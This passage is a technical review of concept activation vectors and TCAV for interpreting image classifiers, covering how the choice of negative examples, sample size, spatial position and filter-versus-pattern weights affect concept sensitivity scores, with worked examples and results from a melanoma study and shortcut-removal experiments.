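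A position where the CAV has a norm of zero contributes nothing to the sensitivity score. For example, a layer might have two positions, left and right, with two features at each. Examples with stripes on the left might give the CAV (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), whose spatial norms are 1 and 0. If a class depends only on the right half of the picture, its gradient might be (0, 0, 2, 1). The sensitivity is then zero, even if the class depends heavily on stripes on the right.

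Nicolson and colleagues found this effect in a network trained to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, TCAV scores were high for "striped" and "triangle", and for versions of both concepts fitted to examples on the left. Scores for the versions fitted to examples on the right often did not differ significantly from those for random CAVs. These results are correct, since the class does depend on position, and the researchers propose using such CAVs to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. But an analyst who did not notice that all the striped examples were on the right would find no evidence that stripes matter to the class. Ordinary collections may well have a similar bias, because photographers often centre their subject. The researchers also have preliminary evidence of position-dependent CAVs in transformers, where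 spatial norms can't reveal them.

A simple fix is to add up each feature over all positions before fitting the classifier, which leaves one weight per feature. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%. It also raised the share of positive evidence from inside the object's outline from 16.1% to 18.6%, which is still very low. It helped with the CAVs for "building" too, which often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps as a sign of sky. But such a CAV can't distinguish left from right, so it would hide a real dependence on position.

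### How many examples are enough

A linear classifier trained on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, each with many thousands of activations, can separate almost any two sets of pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable on the training examples. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found the concept, and many different vectors fit equally well.

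Recommendations on the number of examples differ. *FastCAV* (2025) advises at least 60 per concept, based on how accuracy grows as examples are added. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) found no trend in its importance scores, which were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115 with 10, 20 and 50 examples. It chose 20 because 63 concepts had that many examples, while only 43 had 50. Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding examples generally makes both the vector and the sensitivity scores of single pictures more stable. TCAV scores stay noisier because the sensitivity scores of borderline inputs can still change sign.

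More examples help less if they all share the same flaw. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 250, the accuracy of CAVs from trained classifiers kept improving. CAVs computed as the difference between the two means did well with few examples but then stopped improving. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, one horse on a beach barely moves the mean, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. Averaging has the advantage when the mistakes are unrelated. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which uses the difference of means, adding a few random pictures to the concept examples did not change the results significantly.

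### Concepts that form several clusters

Some concepts have no single direction, however many examples the analyst collects. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes zebras, tigers, lions and cows. Training requires the network to separate the four animals, but doesn't require it to put the two striped ones on one side of a flat boundary and the lions and cows on the other.

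Suppose that zebras lie at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can tell them apart, but no line separates zebras and tigers from lions and cows. The striped animals and the plain ones both have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference between the means is zero and gives no direction. A "striped" CAV computed from only zebras and cows points along (1, 0), while one computed from only tigers and lions points the opposite way, along (−1, 0).

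Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a concept activation region, which may consist of several separate pieces. They fit a classifier that labels each point by its distance from the positive and negative examples, and the region is the set of points labeled positive. They replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions detected concepts in new data substantially more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers.

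TCAR scores correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human labels. The correlations on the three datasets were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV associated yellow wings with American crows and missed the curves in the digit 2.

The design of this comparison favours TCAR. A TCAR score estimates how many of a class's pictures contain the concept, so any accurate concept classifier would do well, even if the network ignored the concept when predicting the class. TCAV measures how sensitive the prediction is to the concept, which need not match how often the concept is present. Regions are therefore a good way to test whether a network encodes a scattered concept, but TCAR doesn't show whether the network uses it.

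### Matching the examples to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they refit the network's last layer on the probe dataset, using the network's own predictions as labels, and check how many of those predictions the new layer reproduces. For a scene classifier, it reproduced 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier with test pictures from the same source as its training data. By this measure neither dataset suits the scene classifier well, but the researchers acknowledge that few datasets have concept labels, so analysts have little choice.

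There is good evidence that CAVs generalise poorly to unfamiliar pictures. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in their test pictures with random ones, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the artificial look of the edited pictures, but visualisations of the CAVs also showed backgrounds, such as roads for "car" and grass for "horse". *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) offers indirect support from concepts that an algorithm discovers without labelled examples. A language model judged these concepts to fit the picture less often when the picture came from outside the training distribution, and the gap was larger in later layers.

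The same background experiment also shows a drawback of matching the probe dataset to the training data. If the horses in the training data stand on grass, a well-matched probe dataset will show horses on grass too, and the CAV will learn both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest adding difficult examples or altering the pictures to break such links, but this makes the probe dataset less like the training data. An analyst can follow both recommendations by matching the general kind of picture, such as its framing and quality, while varying what appears alongside the concept.

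No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the advice directly. Researchers could do so by labeling concepts in the network's training images, fitting CAVs to those images and to several outside collections, and checking which CAVs best predict how the output changes when someone edits the concept in an image.

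## How the negative examples shape the concept

Analysts usually choose the positive examples with some care and take the negative ones from whatever is at hand. But both sets count equally in the calculation. The simplest CAV is the difference between their mean activations,

$$v=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-},$$

so it describes how one set of pictures differs from another, and its label names only one of the two.

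In the toy network with two activations, the striped pictures had a mean of (2.5, 2.5) and the random ones a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the analyst keeps the network, the striped pictures and the four zebras, and changes only the negatives:

| Negatives | Their mean | CAV for "striped" | Sensitivity scores of the zebras | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41, 0.71, 2.12, −0.71 | 0.75 |
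| Dotted | (0.5, 2.5) | (1, 0) | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| Meshed | (2.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | −1, −2, 0, −4 | 0 |

Each score is correct for its own comparison. With $g$ as the gradient of the class logit, the sensitivity to an unscaled CAV is

$$g\cdot v=g\cdot\mu^{+}-g\cdot\mu^{-}.$$

If a CAV is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones, the logit's derivative along it can be positive because the logit rises towards the positive examples or because it falls towards the negative ones. TCAV doesn't separate the two cases. A CAV taken from a classifier's weights has no such simple formula, but it depends on the negatives too.

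### Unrelated concepts with the same negatives

Analysts often test several concepts against one set of negatives, which can make the CAVs resemble each other. Let two concepts have the mean activations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the shared negatives the mean $\mu_0$. Suppose all three are perpendicular and have the same length $r$, so that the concepts have nothing in common. Then

$$\cos(\mu_1-\mu_0,\ \mu_2-\mu_0)=\frac{\mu_1\cdot\mu_2-\mu_1\cdot\mu_0-\mu_2\cdot\mu_0+\mu_0\cdot\mu_0}{\sqrt{2r^2}\,\sqrt{2r^2}}=\frac{r^2}{2r^2}=0.5.$$

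Suppose two concept vectors are each computed as the concept's mean activation minus $\mu_0$, the mean activation of a shared set of negative examples. If all three means are perpendicular and equally long, the vectors are 60 degrees apart because both contain $-\mu_0$. If each concept had its own negatives, with means perpendicular to all the others, the vectors would be 90 degrees apart.

The TCAV scores can go wrong together as well. If the two concepts have means (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the negatives have mean (0, 0, 1), the CAVs before scaling are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). For a class whose logit is $-a_3$, the gradient is (0, 0, −1), and both CAVs have a sensitivity of 1 on every picture. Both concepts therefore get a TCAV score of 1, although the logit depends on neither concept. Random CAVs may not reveal the error, because if both random sets come from the same source as the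 negatives, subtracting one mean from the other cancels $\mu_0$.

The negative examples can also make the similarity between CAVs negative. If the negatives are an equal mixture of $K$ concepts with perpendicular means of equal length, the CAVs of any two of these concepts have a cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Elements, where the CAVs for different colours had negative similarities that were weaker with six colours than with three. They think this happens because the network represents mutually exclusive colours in opposed directions, so that the "red" CAV also means "not blue" and "not green". But a random negative set could produce the same pattern even if the network represented the colours in perpendicular directions, although the formula is only a guide here because their CAVs came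 from classifiers.

### A melanoma classifier

The most detailed practical example comes from skin cancer. Yan and colleagues used CAVs in a 2023 study of skin-cancer diagnosis, but Nicolson and colleagues could not tell which negatives the study had used. Its data were private, so Nicolson and colleagues set up a similar case. They fine-tuned a standard image network on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. The network reached an AUC of 91%.

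The concept examples came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. Each feature can also be labelled "absent". The researchers themselves labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers as possible confounders, which are visible features a network might use even though they are unrelated to the disease. They used 70 pictures per concept and, for random negatives, fitted 30 CAVs with different random seeds.

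With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy. The researchers therefore switched to pictures labelled "absent", which raised accuracy to 60–75%. Classifiers for the confounders reached 80–90%. In their experiments on Elements and ordinary photographs, the researchers focused on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy.

The TCAV scores still looked convincing. Irregular and atypical structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers. The scores hardly differed between the two kinds of negative examples, so even CAVs with accuracy close to chance produced medically plausible results. An analyst who looked only at these scores might have reported that the network reasons much like a doctor.

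The cosine similarities were evidence against this. With "absent" negatives, concepts with opposite meanings were often each other's nearest neighbours. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts shared their negatives. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, but this only weakly supports their explanation, because CAVs with near-chance accuracy are probably mostly noise, which would hide any pattern. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, because those trained with random negatives were too inaccurate and those trained with "absent" negatives did not seem to represent their labelled concepts.

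There may be a simpler reason for the similarity. Regular and irregular vessels are both vessels, and the "absent" pictures have none. Let $p$ be the change in mean activations when vessels are present, and let $r$ be a perpendicular change that is added for regular vessels and subtracted for irregular ones. The two CAVs are then

$$v_{\text{regular}}=p+r,\qquad v_{\text{irregular}}=p-r,$$

and their cosine similarity is

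$$\frac{\lVert p\rVert^2-\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

This is positive whenever the presence of vessels changes the activations more than their regularity does. On this account, the first CAV correctly represents "regular vessels rather than no vessels", and the mistake is reading it as "regular rather than irregular". Using the irregular pictures as negatives for the regular ones would remove $p$ and leave $2r$.

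The confounders had better CAVs, but the conclusions about them were hardly more certain. The CAV for dark borders relied mainly on the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example pictures raised the CAV accuracy for all three confounders and made their scores significant in more layers. After this change, there was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. For rulers, the scores indicated a positive influence on the melanoma prediction in one layer and a negative influence in a later layer, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

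### Choosing what to compare with

Random negatives usually come from the network's own training set. Wenkmann and Garreau, for example, draw them uniformly from it. The CAV then reflects how the concept pictures differ from the average training picture. About 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, are dog breeds, so a "striped" CAV fitted to pictures of cloth may partly represent the absence of dogs.

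A random set may also contain the concept. If a share $\pi$ of the random pictures show it, and these resemble the positive examples, then

$$\mu^{+}-\mu_{\text{random}}=(1-\pi)\,(\mu^{+}-\mu_{\text{absent}}).$$

The difference shrinks but keeps its direction, and the noise from using a limited number of pictures doesn't shrink with it, so at $\pi=0.4$ the analyst needs almost three times as many pictures for an equally precise vector. The measured accuracy also falls, because the test counts a correct detection in a random picture as an error. A classifier that is right 75% of the time against "absent" pictures would score 65% against this random set, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 56%. The low accuracies in the melanoma study could therefore come largely from concepts that are common in random pictures of lesions. The effect should be small for stripes in ordinary photographs.

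Pictures without the concept avoid this problem if the labels are complete. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses such negatives for every concept in its library. In medicine, however, the positives and negatives may differ in much more than the concept. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) fits a CAV for an enlarged heart, using chest X-rays with that diagnosis as positives and X-rays without it as negatives. If most of the negatives came from healthy people, such a CAV could partly represent illness in general.

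An analyst can distinguish similar concepts by using one as the negative set for the other, which produces a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have similar CAVs when each is compared with random pictures. For striped, dotted and meshed textures, they used pictures of the other two as the negative set for each. Their well-known results for zebras and fire engines are relative scores. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) defines CAVs in general as relative, pointing from one concept's activations to another's.

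Relative scores can rank concepts but can't show that any of them matters. With two concepts, the CAVs are exact opposites, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. Suppose the zebra logit rises by 4 when moving from neutral pictures towards "striped" and by 3 when moving towards "dotted". Dots raise the logit, but the relative score for "dotted" is 0 because stripes raise it more.

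Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also use other concepts as negatives, but recommend leaving out those that resemble the target if there is enough compute to do so. They report that this consistently improves CAV quality. However, one of their quality measures, the cosine similarity between the CAV and new examples of the concept, could also rise if the CAV picked up features that similar concepts share. For example, a "black hair" CAV trained without brown hair among its negatives can shift towards representing hair in general. Leaving out similar concepts is therefore reasonable when testing whether hair matters, but it undermines a test of hair colour.

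*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes a method that averages only the positive activations to remove the influence of random negatives. This still involves a choice of negative, because it amounts to comparing the concept with an input whose activations are all zero. Every CAV therefore keeps whatever activations all pictures have in common. If this common part is three times as long as the part specific to each concept, and all the parts are perpendicular to one another, any two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

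### Pairs that differ only in the concept

The most controlled negatives are copies of the positive pictures without the concept. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, made such pairs by adding a green box to cartoon birds and light reflections to photographs of skin lesions. They then measured the average cosine similarity between each CAV and the actual change in activations in each pair:

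| How the CAV was computed | Examples | Green box | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Matched pairs | 0.824 | 0.617 |
| Difference of means | Ordinary pictures from the dataset | 0.563 | 0.469 |
| Classifier weights | Matched pairs | 0.101 | 0.343 |
| Classifier weights | Ordinary pictures from the dataset | 0.042 | 0.328 |

The comparison favours matched pairs, because the difference of means over a set of pairs is the average of the same changes used as the standard. The score of 0.617 is therefore probably close to the best any single vector could reach for reflections. Better negatives made little difference for CAVs taken from classifier weights.

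Pairs help because they give both sets the same mix of everything except the concept. Matching the pictures one to one has no effect on the difference of means, since the average of the paired differences is $\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$ however the analyst pairs them. An analyst who can't edit pictures can get part of the benefit by choosing negatives with similar backgrounds and framing.

Edits can introduce unintended differences. In some of Bareeva and colleagues' pictures, the green box covers much of the bird's beak. They expect using many pairs to reduce this effect, but averaging helps only if the box covers different things in different pictures. If it often covers the beak, the CAV will partly represent the absence of a beak. Removing a concept also means putting something in its place. For example, Pahde and colleagues' negatives show birds with other beaks rather than birds without beaks.

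Holding everything else constant can also tie the CAV to one setting. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image networks on ten changes, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. Exact pairs are rarely available for real pictures, so they matched each picture to one with similar activations in the same setting. The change had a consistent direction within a setting, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one setting matched the change in another in only 52.2%. Both figures count results significantly above a random baseline, so even 99.1% doesn't mean that the directions agreed closely.

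How well a direction carried over depended on the concept and the network. The change from dog to horse carried over between styles of picture in 99.3% of tests, but the change from dry to wet carried over between settings in only 18.3%. For clean to dirty, one network trained on class labels failed on 11 of 12 combinations of settings, while a network trained on captioned pictures failed on one. A CAV fitted to matched pairs of clean and dirty kitchens may therefore be accurate for kitchens but fail on carpets. Pairs from several settings make this easier to detect, provided the analyst also fits a separate CAV to each setting and compares them.

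### What to disclose

Analysts reporting a TCAV result should name both sides of the comparison, for example "striped rather than dotted or meshed". They should also report where the negatives came from, how many there were, and roughly what share contained the concept, which they can estimate by looking through a sample. The classifier's accuracy means little without this information.

If a study covers several concepts, it should report which of them shared negatives and the cosine similarities between their CAVs, especially for concepts with opposite meanings. It should also report the TCAV scores for at least one other reasonable set of negatives. Stable scores are not enough to validate the CAVs, as the melanoma study shows, but if a score changes sign, the conclusion depends on the choice of negatives.

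## Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

Even with good examples, the CAV depends on how the analyst computes it. In the green-box test by Bareeva and colleagues, a CAV taken from a classifier's weights was almost perpendicular to the actual change in activations, while the difference of means over the same pairs was much better aligned with it. The weights that best separate two groups often don't point from one group to the other, so this result doesn't mean the classifier was bad at detecting boxes.

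Brain researchers met this problem before TCAV existed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two sensors. The first records a brain signal $s$ plus the heartbeat $d$, and the second records only the heartbeat:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two sensors' weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records none of the signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

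Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter. The direction in which the signal appears in the data, here (1, 0), is the pattern. The heartbeat is a distractor, which is variation unrelated to the signal that still influences the weights. In an image network, a distractor might be the lighting or the background. A filter-CAV is a CAV taken from a classifier's weights, and a pattern-CAV estimates how the activations change with the concept.

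The distractor can affect the direction of the weights more than the signal does. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same example, with the signal along (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1). Only weights perpendicular to (1, 1) cancel the distractor, so the weights turn when the distractor's direction changes. A change in the signal's direction alters only their length or sign. Unstructured noise, which is equally strong in every direction, does not turn the weights. No weights can cancel it, and the shortest weights that recover the signal then point along the signal.

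### The linear discriminant

The linear discriminant, a classic linear classifier, shows exactly how far the weights turn. Let $\delta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$ be the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix within each group, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The classifier looks for weights $w$ that put the two means far apart relative to the spread:

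$$J(w)=\frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}.$$

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which requires $\Sigma w$ to be proportional to $\delta$. Hence

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

If the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable, their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the classifier's weight vector points along the difference between the class means. Otherwise, multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ usually rotates the weight vector away from that direction.

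Suppose a concept raises the first of two activations by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so that $\delta=(1,0)$. Both activations have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

$$w\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter is about 39 degrees away from the pattern but is the better detector, because the second activation helps predict the noise in the first. With normally distributed activations, the filter classifies 80% of pictures correctly, compared with 69% for the pattern.

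Now let the class logit have the gradient (1, 2). The sensitivity to the pattern is $1\times1+2\times0=1$, and the sensitivity to the filter, before scaling, is $1\times1-2\times0.8=-0.6$. If every picture of the class has this gradient, the TCAV score is 1 with the pattern-CAV and 0 with the filter-CAV.

TCAV is meant to measure how a concept affects a class's logit, and the pattern is a better direction for this than the filter. Pictures with the concept differ from the others by (1, 0) on average, and a step in that direction raises the logit. A step along the filter also lowers the second activation, which the class depends on but the concept doesn't affect.

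How often the two CAVs disagree depends on the gradients. If the gradients pointed in random directions, two vectors $\theta$ degrees apart would give opposite signs in a fraction $\theta/180$ of cases, which is 21% at 39 degrees. Real gradients aren't random, so this is only a rough guide.

An analyst who has only a filter $w$ can convert it to a pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern for a single filter is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data. For the linear discriminant, this gives the difference of means, which is easier to compute directly.

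Haufe and colleagues also tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 recordings from 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The filters also had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights hardly changed from one dataset to the next and would have passed a significance test. Refitting a filter-CAV many times may therefore not expose an error caused by a distractor.

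### Scaling and regularisation

Pahde and colleagues brought the distinction to CAVs. To get a filter, the analyst predicts the concept label $t$ from the activations. For the pattern-CAV, they reverse the regression and predict each activation from the label:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

With yes/no labels coded 1 and 0, the formula gives the difference of means. It also works for graded labels, such as lesion size.

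Pahde and colleagues compare the two kinds of CAV on simulated points in two dimensions, with the concept along the horizontal axis. One experiment adds noise along a tilted line. If that line has the direction $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$ and the remaining noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the best separating weights are proportional to

$$\left(1,\ -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}\right).$$

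At $\tau=45°$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the weights point about 40 degrees away from the concept direction. They are correct only when the extra noise lies exactly along that direction or perpendicular to it. The pattern-CAV stays on the concept direction throughout. A related test used a classifier built to be insensitive to the concept. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every noise angle, while the filter-CAV gave positive or negative values depending on the angle.

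Another experiment multiplies the horizontal axis by 1,000. The concept now produces a much larger change, but the filter's horizontal weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000, because the smaller weight on the larger number has the same effect. Suppose the original filter was (1, 0.05), with the 0.05 due to chance. The new filter is then (0.001, 0.05), which is almost perpendicular to the concept.

Rescaling an activation can reverse a TCAV result without changing the network's predictions. In the example with gradient (1, 2), doubling the second activation and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The gradient becomes (1, 1) and the filter becomes (1, −0.4), so the filter's sensitivity changes from −0.6 to 0.6. The pattern's sensitivity is still 1. In general, multiplying an activation by $\gamma$ divides its gradient by $\gamma$ and multiplies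 its entry in the pattern by $\gamma$, so their product stays the same. The filter's entry is divided by $\gamma$, like the gradient, so their product is divided by $\gamma^2$.

Pahde and colleagues' proof shows that the pattern-CAV scales with the activations while the sensitivity score stays the same, although they describe the pattern-CAV itself as invariant to feature scaling. They found that rescaling the activations before fitting brought filter-CAVs closer to the true direction in real networks, though not as close as pattern-CAVs. They add that analysts often skip this step.

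Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also turns the filter. With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights become

$$w\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ swamps the correlations in $\Sigma$, and the filter approaches the difference of means. In the original example, the weights are proportional to $(1,\,-0.8/(1+\lambda))$ and the sensitivity to $1-1.6/(1+\lambda)$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and positive above it. A software setting can therefore decide whether the TCAV score is 0 or 1.

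In the simulated brain recordings, a ridge-type penalty also raised the filter's correlation with the true pattern, from 0.44 to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65. Haufe and colleagues nevertheless reject regularisation as a way to make filters interpretable. Analysts normally choose the penalty that gives the best predictions, which needn't be the one that gives the best direction. Sparsity doesn't make a filter interpretable either, because a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal that is spread over many sensors.

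### Tests in image networks

These examples matter only if real activations contain structured distractors. Kindermans and colleagues looked for them in VGG16. For each neuron, they estimated which part of the input carried its signal, subtracted that part, and checked how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from the rest. If the estimate is good, the model should predict the output poorly.

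Estimates based on the neuron's weights removed some of the signal in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Estimates based on learned patterns did much better in every layer, which suggests that the network's weights cancel a lot of noise. But when the researchers covered parts of a picture in order of their estimated importance, the linear pattern identified the important parts less well than the weights did. A version with separate patterns for active and inactive neurons did best.

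Pahde and colleagues tested CAVs on three concepts whose true direction they could find by adding the concept to a picture or removing it. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and used the interchangeable parts of the FunnyBirds cartoons. The pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the filter-CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, for all three datasets. As expected, the filter-CAV was better at separating pictures with and without the concept.

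As in the green-box test, this standard favours the difference of means. It is still the relevant standard for TCAV, which is meant to measure how the logit responds to the change the concept causes in the activations.

The effect on TCAV scores depended on the network. For FunnyBirds, Pahde and colleagues measured how far the score of each class's defining part was from the neutral 0.5. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-CAVs averaged the maximum distance of 0.5 across the ten classes. Filter-CAVs from four kinds of linear model averaged smaller distances. For some wings, a VGG16 filter-CAV gave a small positive contribution at the wing and a larger negative one from noise elsewhere in the picture, so the total had the wrong sign.

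In ResNet18, every kind of CAV got the maximum score. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to how the network spreads information. In the examples they show, the sensitivity was positive across the whole image, not only at the defining part, which leaves less room for noise from irrelevant regions. But their measure ignores the sign, so a filter-CAV that wrongly gave a TCAV score of 0 would also count as perfect. The measure may understate how often filter-CAVs go wrong.

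### Removing a shortcut

Researchers also use CAVs to make a network stop relying on an unwanted clue, such as the time stamp. In the method that Pahde and colleagues tested, RR-ClArC, they continue training the network with an extra penalty,

$$\big(\nabla h(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

which is the squared sensitivity to the clue's CAV, $v$. If $v$ points in the wrong direction, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing.

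They then added the clue to every test picture and measured accuracy. In the table, "best filter-CAV" is the highest accuracy among the four kinds of linear model. The last column gives accuracy on clean pictures before and after correction with the pattern-CAV.

| Network | Clue | Uncorrected (%) | Best filter-CAV (%) | Pattern-CAV (%) | Clean pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Time stamp | 28 | 37 | 69 | 82 → 80 |
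| VGG16 | Brightness | 50 | 70 | 75 | 78 → 78 |
| VGG16 | Band-aid | 75 | 78 | 79 | 83 → 82 |
| ResNet18 | Time stamp | 54 | 60 | 73 | 84 → 76 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 48 | 74 | 67 | 76 → 75 |
| ResNet18 | Band-aid | 79 | 79 | 79 | 84 → 83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Time stamp | 55 | 55 | 61 | 87 → 86 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 | 79 → 74 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 82 | 82 | 79 | 87 → 84 |

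The pattern-CAV helped most with the time stamp in VGG16, where accuracy rose by 41 points with little loss on clean pictures. It did worse than the best filter-CAV for brightness in ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues say this may be because other useful signals were correlated with brightness. Removing the time stamp in ResNet18 lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 points.

The band-aids were already in the dataset, whereas the researchers had planted the other two clues. The results for band-aids were much weaker, partly because the uncorrected ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 hardly relied on them. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-CAV lowered accuracy both with and without the band-aid.

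Lower sensitivity to the time stamp didn't always go with higher accuracy. In VGG16, the logistic-regression CAV left the TCAV score for the true time-stamp direction 0.07 from neutral, compared with 0.10 for the pattern-CAV. But accuracy on stamped pictures was only 37% with the logistic-regression CAV, compared with 69% with the pattern-CAV.

There is little independent evidence. The green-box comparison comes from a team that overlaps with this one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) re-implemented two CAV-based methods, RR-ClArC and a simpler one that projects the CAV's direction out of the activations, and three methods that don't use CAVs. They used small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally performed better than the others. The most consistent method, which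 Bender had helped to develop, adds edited pictures to the training data. Because the study compares whole correction methods, its ranking can't show whether pattern-CAVs are better than filter-CAVs.

Delzer and Bender found that settings are hard to choose reliably when the validation data contain few pictures that break the link between the clue and the class. Pahde and colleagues used a validation set to choose the strength of their penalty separately for each CAV, and the values ranged from 100,000 to 5 billion. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from tuning.

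### When the two kinds of CAV nearly agree

*FastCAV* arrives at the same vector as Pahde and colleagues with a different aim. The paper presents it as a quick substitute for a support vector machine, not as a correction. The method subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the positive ones. With $n^{+}$ positive and $n^{-}$ negative examples, the result is

$$\mu^{+}-\frac{n^{+}\mu^{+}+n^{-}\mu^{-}}{n^{+}+n^{-}}=\frac{n^{-}}{n^{+}+n^{-}}\,(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}),$$

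which has the same direction as the pattern-CAV. Schnoor and colleagues list the two formulas side by side. FastCAV was 46 times faster than the support vector machine on average and about equally accurate.

FastCAV and the support vector machine also gave fairly similar vectors. Their cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of 26 to 36 degrees. If gradients pointed in random directions, roughly 14–20% of sensitivities would have opposite signs. The TCAV scores nevertheless led to similar conclusions for well-known cases such as stripes on zebras and red on fire engines. For the four top-ranked concepts for police vans, the scores were 0.80 to 0.88 with FastCAV and 0.70 to 0.78 with the support vector machine. These cases have no known correct score, so the agreement doesn't show that either method is right.

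The number of examples may explain why the vectors are so much closer here than in the green-box test. A support vector machine builds its weights only from the support vectors, which are the examples on the margin around the boundary or on the wrong side of that margin. With 50 positive and 50 negative pictures and at least 100,000 activations, 52–88% of the positive examples and 79–99.7% of the negative ones were support vectors. Adding up most of the positives and subtracting most of the negatives gives something close to a difference of means. With thousands of pictures, a classifier can learn which activations vary together and cancel more of the noise, which would turn its weights further from the pattern. Fitting both CAVs to increasingly large samples of the same concept would test this explanation.

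The full linear discriminant is a poor choice with only 120 pictures, which are far too few to estimate how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together. In RegNetY, a very large image network, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 97% for FastCAV. It beat FastCAV in one of the eight networks, by 89% to 83%.

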